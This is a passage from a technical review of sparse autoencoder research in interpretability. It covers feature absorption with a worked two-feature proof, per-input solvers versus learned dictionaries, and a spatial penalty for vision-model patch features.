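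O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many layers of computation. Their argument can be extended to how the network reads features, which can also take several layers. A feed-forward layer followed by the next layer's weights has roughly the form of an encoder with one hidden layer, so a network could correct some interference before it uses a feature. Anthropic's concern is therefore weaker for the deeper encoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 than for sparse coding with 100 steps.

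That encoder's higher interpretability scores do not show that the network uses its features. A Google DeepMind experiment on GPT-2 XL shows that interpretable features do not always have the most influence on the network. The team took the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Adding this vector to the activations for other prompts steers the model towards weddings. Almost all the strongest SAE features in the vector were interpretable, but a vector built from hand-picked interpretable features steered much worse than the original. Steering improved only when the vector included some features that were active on the negative sentence, and the team could not explain why these mattered so much. However, a single SAE feature for anger steered better than the full vector for anger, so interpretable features can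 also affect the output.

A linear encoder may be good enough to detect features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on their synthetic activations, using the true features as labels. Each probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, the same form an SAE encoder has for each feature. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A one-pass encoder could therefore have detected these features much better than the trained SAEs did. This is consistent with the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, which concerns the exact strengths of features rather than their detection.

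Unlike SAEs, the probes were trained with labels, so the shortfall must come from what SAEs learn without them. One likely reason is that the SAEs had only a quarter as many directions as there were features. With so few directions, minimising squared error favours directions that mix several features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied superposition by setting the number of activation dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less of the variance. SAEs that use matching pursuit explained more of it but recovered the true features less well. This supports the worry about strong solvers, at least for matching pursuit.

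### Feature absorption

An SAE can also lower its loss by learning the wrong directions when features form a hierarchy. For example, a feature for the word "short" never occurs without the more general feature "starts with S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) show that an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding the general feature's direction to the specific feature's direction and leaving the general feature's entry in the code at zero whenever the specific feature is active. They call this feature absorption.

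Their proof uses a general feature f₁ and a specific feature f₂ with perpendicular directions of length 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

    encoder weights:      w₁ = f₁ − δ f₂     w₂ = f₂
    decoder directions:   d₁ = f₁            d₂ = f₂ + δ f₁

    input f₁:             code (1, 0)        reconstruction f₁
    input f₁ + f₂:        code (1 − δ, 1)    reconstruction (1 − δ) f₁ + f₂ + δ f₁ = f₁ + f₂

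The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average sum of the code's entries is

    p₁₁ (2 − δ) + p₁₀

This average falls as δ rises, so the L1 penalty favours full absorption if the specific feature ever occurs. If the general feature is active in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, the average is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption.

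In the proof, d₂ can become longer than 1, which by itself reduces the penalty. If training fixes the length of d₂ at 1, the second entry of the code must be √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the average with full absorption is 0.271. The saving is smaller, but absorption still has the lower loss.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four perpendicular features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one), it absorbed the general feature. Absorption became partial when the general feature's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the code's entry for the general feature was 0.22 instead of 1, and it fell to zero when the general feature's strength was 0.75. A weaker form of absorption remained even when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

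Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But the "short" feature's activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting that activation to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but it had no significant effect after they had removed the probe's direction from the feature's direction.

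Unlike interpretability scores, this experiment tests influence on the model's output. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser SAEs.

### Would a per-input solver absorb features too?

Sun and colleagues attribute absorption to the shared encoder. According to Papernotes, the per-input solvers in their experiments used the dictionary of an already trained SAE. The experiments therefore don't show whether a dictionary learned with an exact solver would absorb features.

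We can calculate the answer for the two-feature example. The table gives the lowest possible value of Q for each input, with λ = 0.1 and directions of length 1. The average uses the frequencies above and counts the remaining inputs as zero.

| Dictionary | Q for f₁ | Q for f₁ + f₂ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.0975 | 0.195 | 0.0293 |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0.0975 | 0.139 | 0.0264 |

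The amortization gap is zero in both rows, but the dictionary with absorption has the lower loss. Classical dictionary learning with this penalty should therefore absorb the general feature too. If the dictionary is fixed at the true directions, the solver activates both features for f₁ + f₂ and no absorption occurs. A sparsity penalty and a learned dictionary are enough to cause absorption, even without an encoder.

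Restricting the encoder can still prevent absorption, which Sun and colleagues' account does not predict. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption disappears in a simple setup if the encoder has to use the same weights as the decoder. The encoder then detects the general feature using f₁ itself, which gives 1 whether or not f₂ is present, so it can't turn the general entry off. This prevents absorption because the dictionary has to adapt to the restricted encoder.

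Refinement may have eliminated absorption on Gemma partly because of how Sun and colleagues measured it. According to Papernotes, their metric counts cases in which the general SAE feature is inactive and a related one is active instead. If refinement makes the general feature even slightly active, the case no longer counts, although the related feature's direction still contains part of the general feature's direction.

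A clearer test would learn two dictionaries from the same synthetic data, with a known hierarchy and the same penalty, using an ordinary encoder for one and a solver run to convergence for the other. The cosine between the learned direction for each specific feature and its parent's true direction would measure absorption in the dictionary. If only the encoder's dictionary mixed the two, the encoder would be responsible, but if both did, the objective would be enough to explain absorption. Running the solver again from the true dictionary would show whether training moves away from it or merely fails to find it.

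Some methods keep an SAE's encoder and change its training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes absorption to training objectives that constrain the SAE too little. Its method disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and the paper reports less absorption and better performance on data unlike the training data.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (*C²R*) also fault the objective, but their diagnosis is nearly the opposite of Sun and colleagues'. They argue that optimising each input separately lets an SAE represent the same concept with different features on different inputs, and they add a penalty for this inconsistency. If they are right, replacing the shared encoder with a separate optimisation for each input would not remove the cause of the inconsistency.

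### The assumption that activations are independent

The usual SAE loss is a sum over activations, so it ignores which activations come from neighbouring words or parts of an image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) examines this in DINOv2, a vision model that divides each image into patches and produces an activation for each one. Shuffling the patches, along with their codes, leaves the SAE's loss unchanged. But objects and textures in real images extend over many patches, and a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image did.

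Suppose two neighbouring patches show grass and the dictionary contains two almost identical directions for grass. The penalty in an ordinary SAE is the same whether both patches use one direction or each uses a different one. Training therefore doesn't discourage splitting a concept across several features, which leaves holes in the area where each feature is active.

Their Spatial-SAE writes the code of patch i as s_i + r_i, where s_i is a smooth part shared with the neighbours and r_i contains local detail. It adds the following term to the usual loss, with sums over patches i and pairs of neighbours (i, j):

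    (μ/2) [ Σ w_ij ||s_i − s_j||²  +  κ Σ ||r_i||²  −  Σ w_ij ||r_i − r_j||² ]

The weight w_ij measures how closely two patches are connected, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and κ is large enough to keep the sum of the last two terms from being negative. The first term penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring codes. The last two favour local detail that differs from one patch to the next. With w_ij = 1, using a different grass direction in the smooth part of each patch adds a penalty of μ, while using the same direction adds none.

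The encoder also changes. It estimates the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours, without using the patch itself, then encodes what the estimate doesn't explain.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic 16 × 16 grids with known features, which they generated by a different process from the one the penalty assumes. The table shows how often the Spatial-SAE beat an ordinary SAE in 300 matched runs for each type.

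| SAE type | MCC | F1 for active features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

For three of the four types, recovery usually improved while reconstruction always got worse, as one would expect if the ordinary loss favours the wrong features. The penalty accounted for some of the improvement beyond the new encoder, since it raised F1 throughout the sweep, by up to 6.9 percentage points, compared with the same two-part model with μ = 0.

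On DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled objects and regions, the best SAE feature for each labelled class was compared with a linear probe. For TopK SAEs, the feature's F1 score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. A measure of how similar codes are within the same region rose from 15.5 to 25.9, though a penalty on differences between neighbours would raise this measure almost automatically. A language model that was not told which method had produced the features also rated them as more interpretable. Reconstruction became substantially worse, with the share of variance explained falling by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for the finest ones.

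These results support the claim that treating patches as independent breaks up visual concepts, but they don't fully separate the objective from the encoder. If neighbouring codes depend on each other, the best code for a patch depends on other patches, and an encoder that receives only one patch lacks some of the information it needs. Bayer and colleagues found the same problem in sequence models whose encoders received only part of the data. The results also concern agreement with human labels, but DINOv2 may use the fine detail that the Spatial-SAE reconstructs poorly.

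### Whether neurons already separate features

The theorems about recovering more features than dimensions assume superposition. Cui and colleagues write that neurons in language models rarely correspond to distinct features, which fits that assumption. If each feature had its own neuron, features would not interfere in the neurons' activations, and the theorems would not apply there. Superposition is still possible if a neuron rarely responds to two unrelated concepts at once, because sparse features that share a neuron would rarely be active together. Researchers also train many SAEs on the vector to which each layer adds its output. This vector usually has fewer dimensions than a single layer has neurons, so features can overlap in it even if each neuron responds to only one feature.
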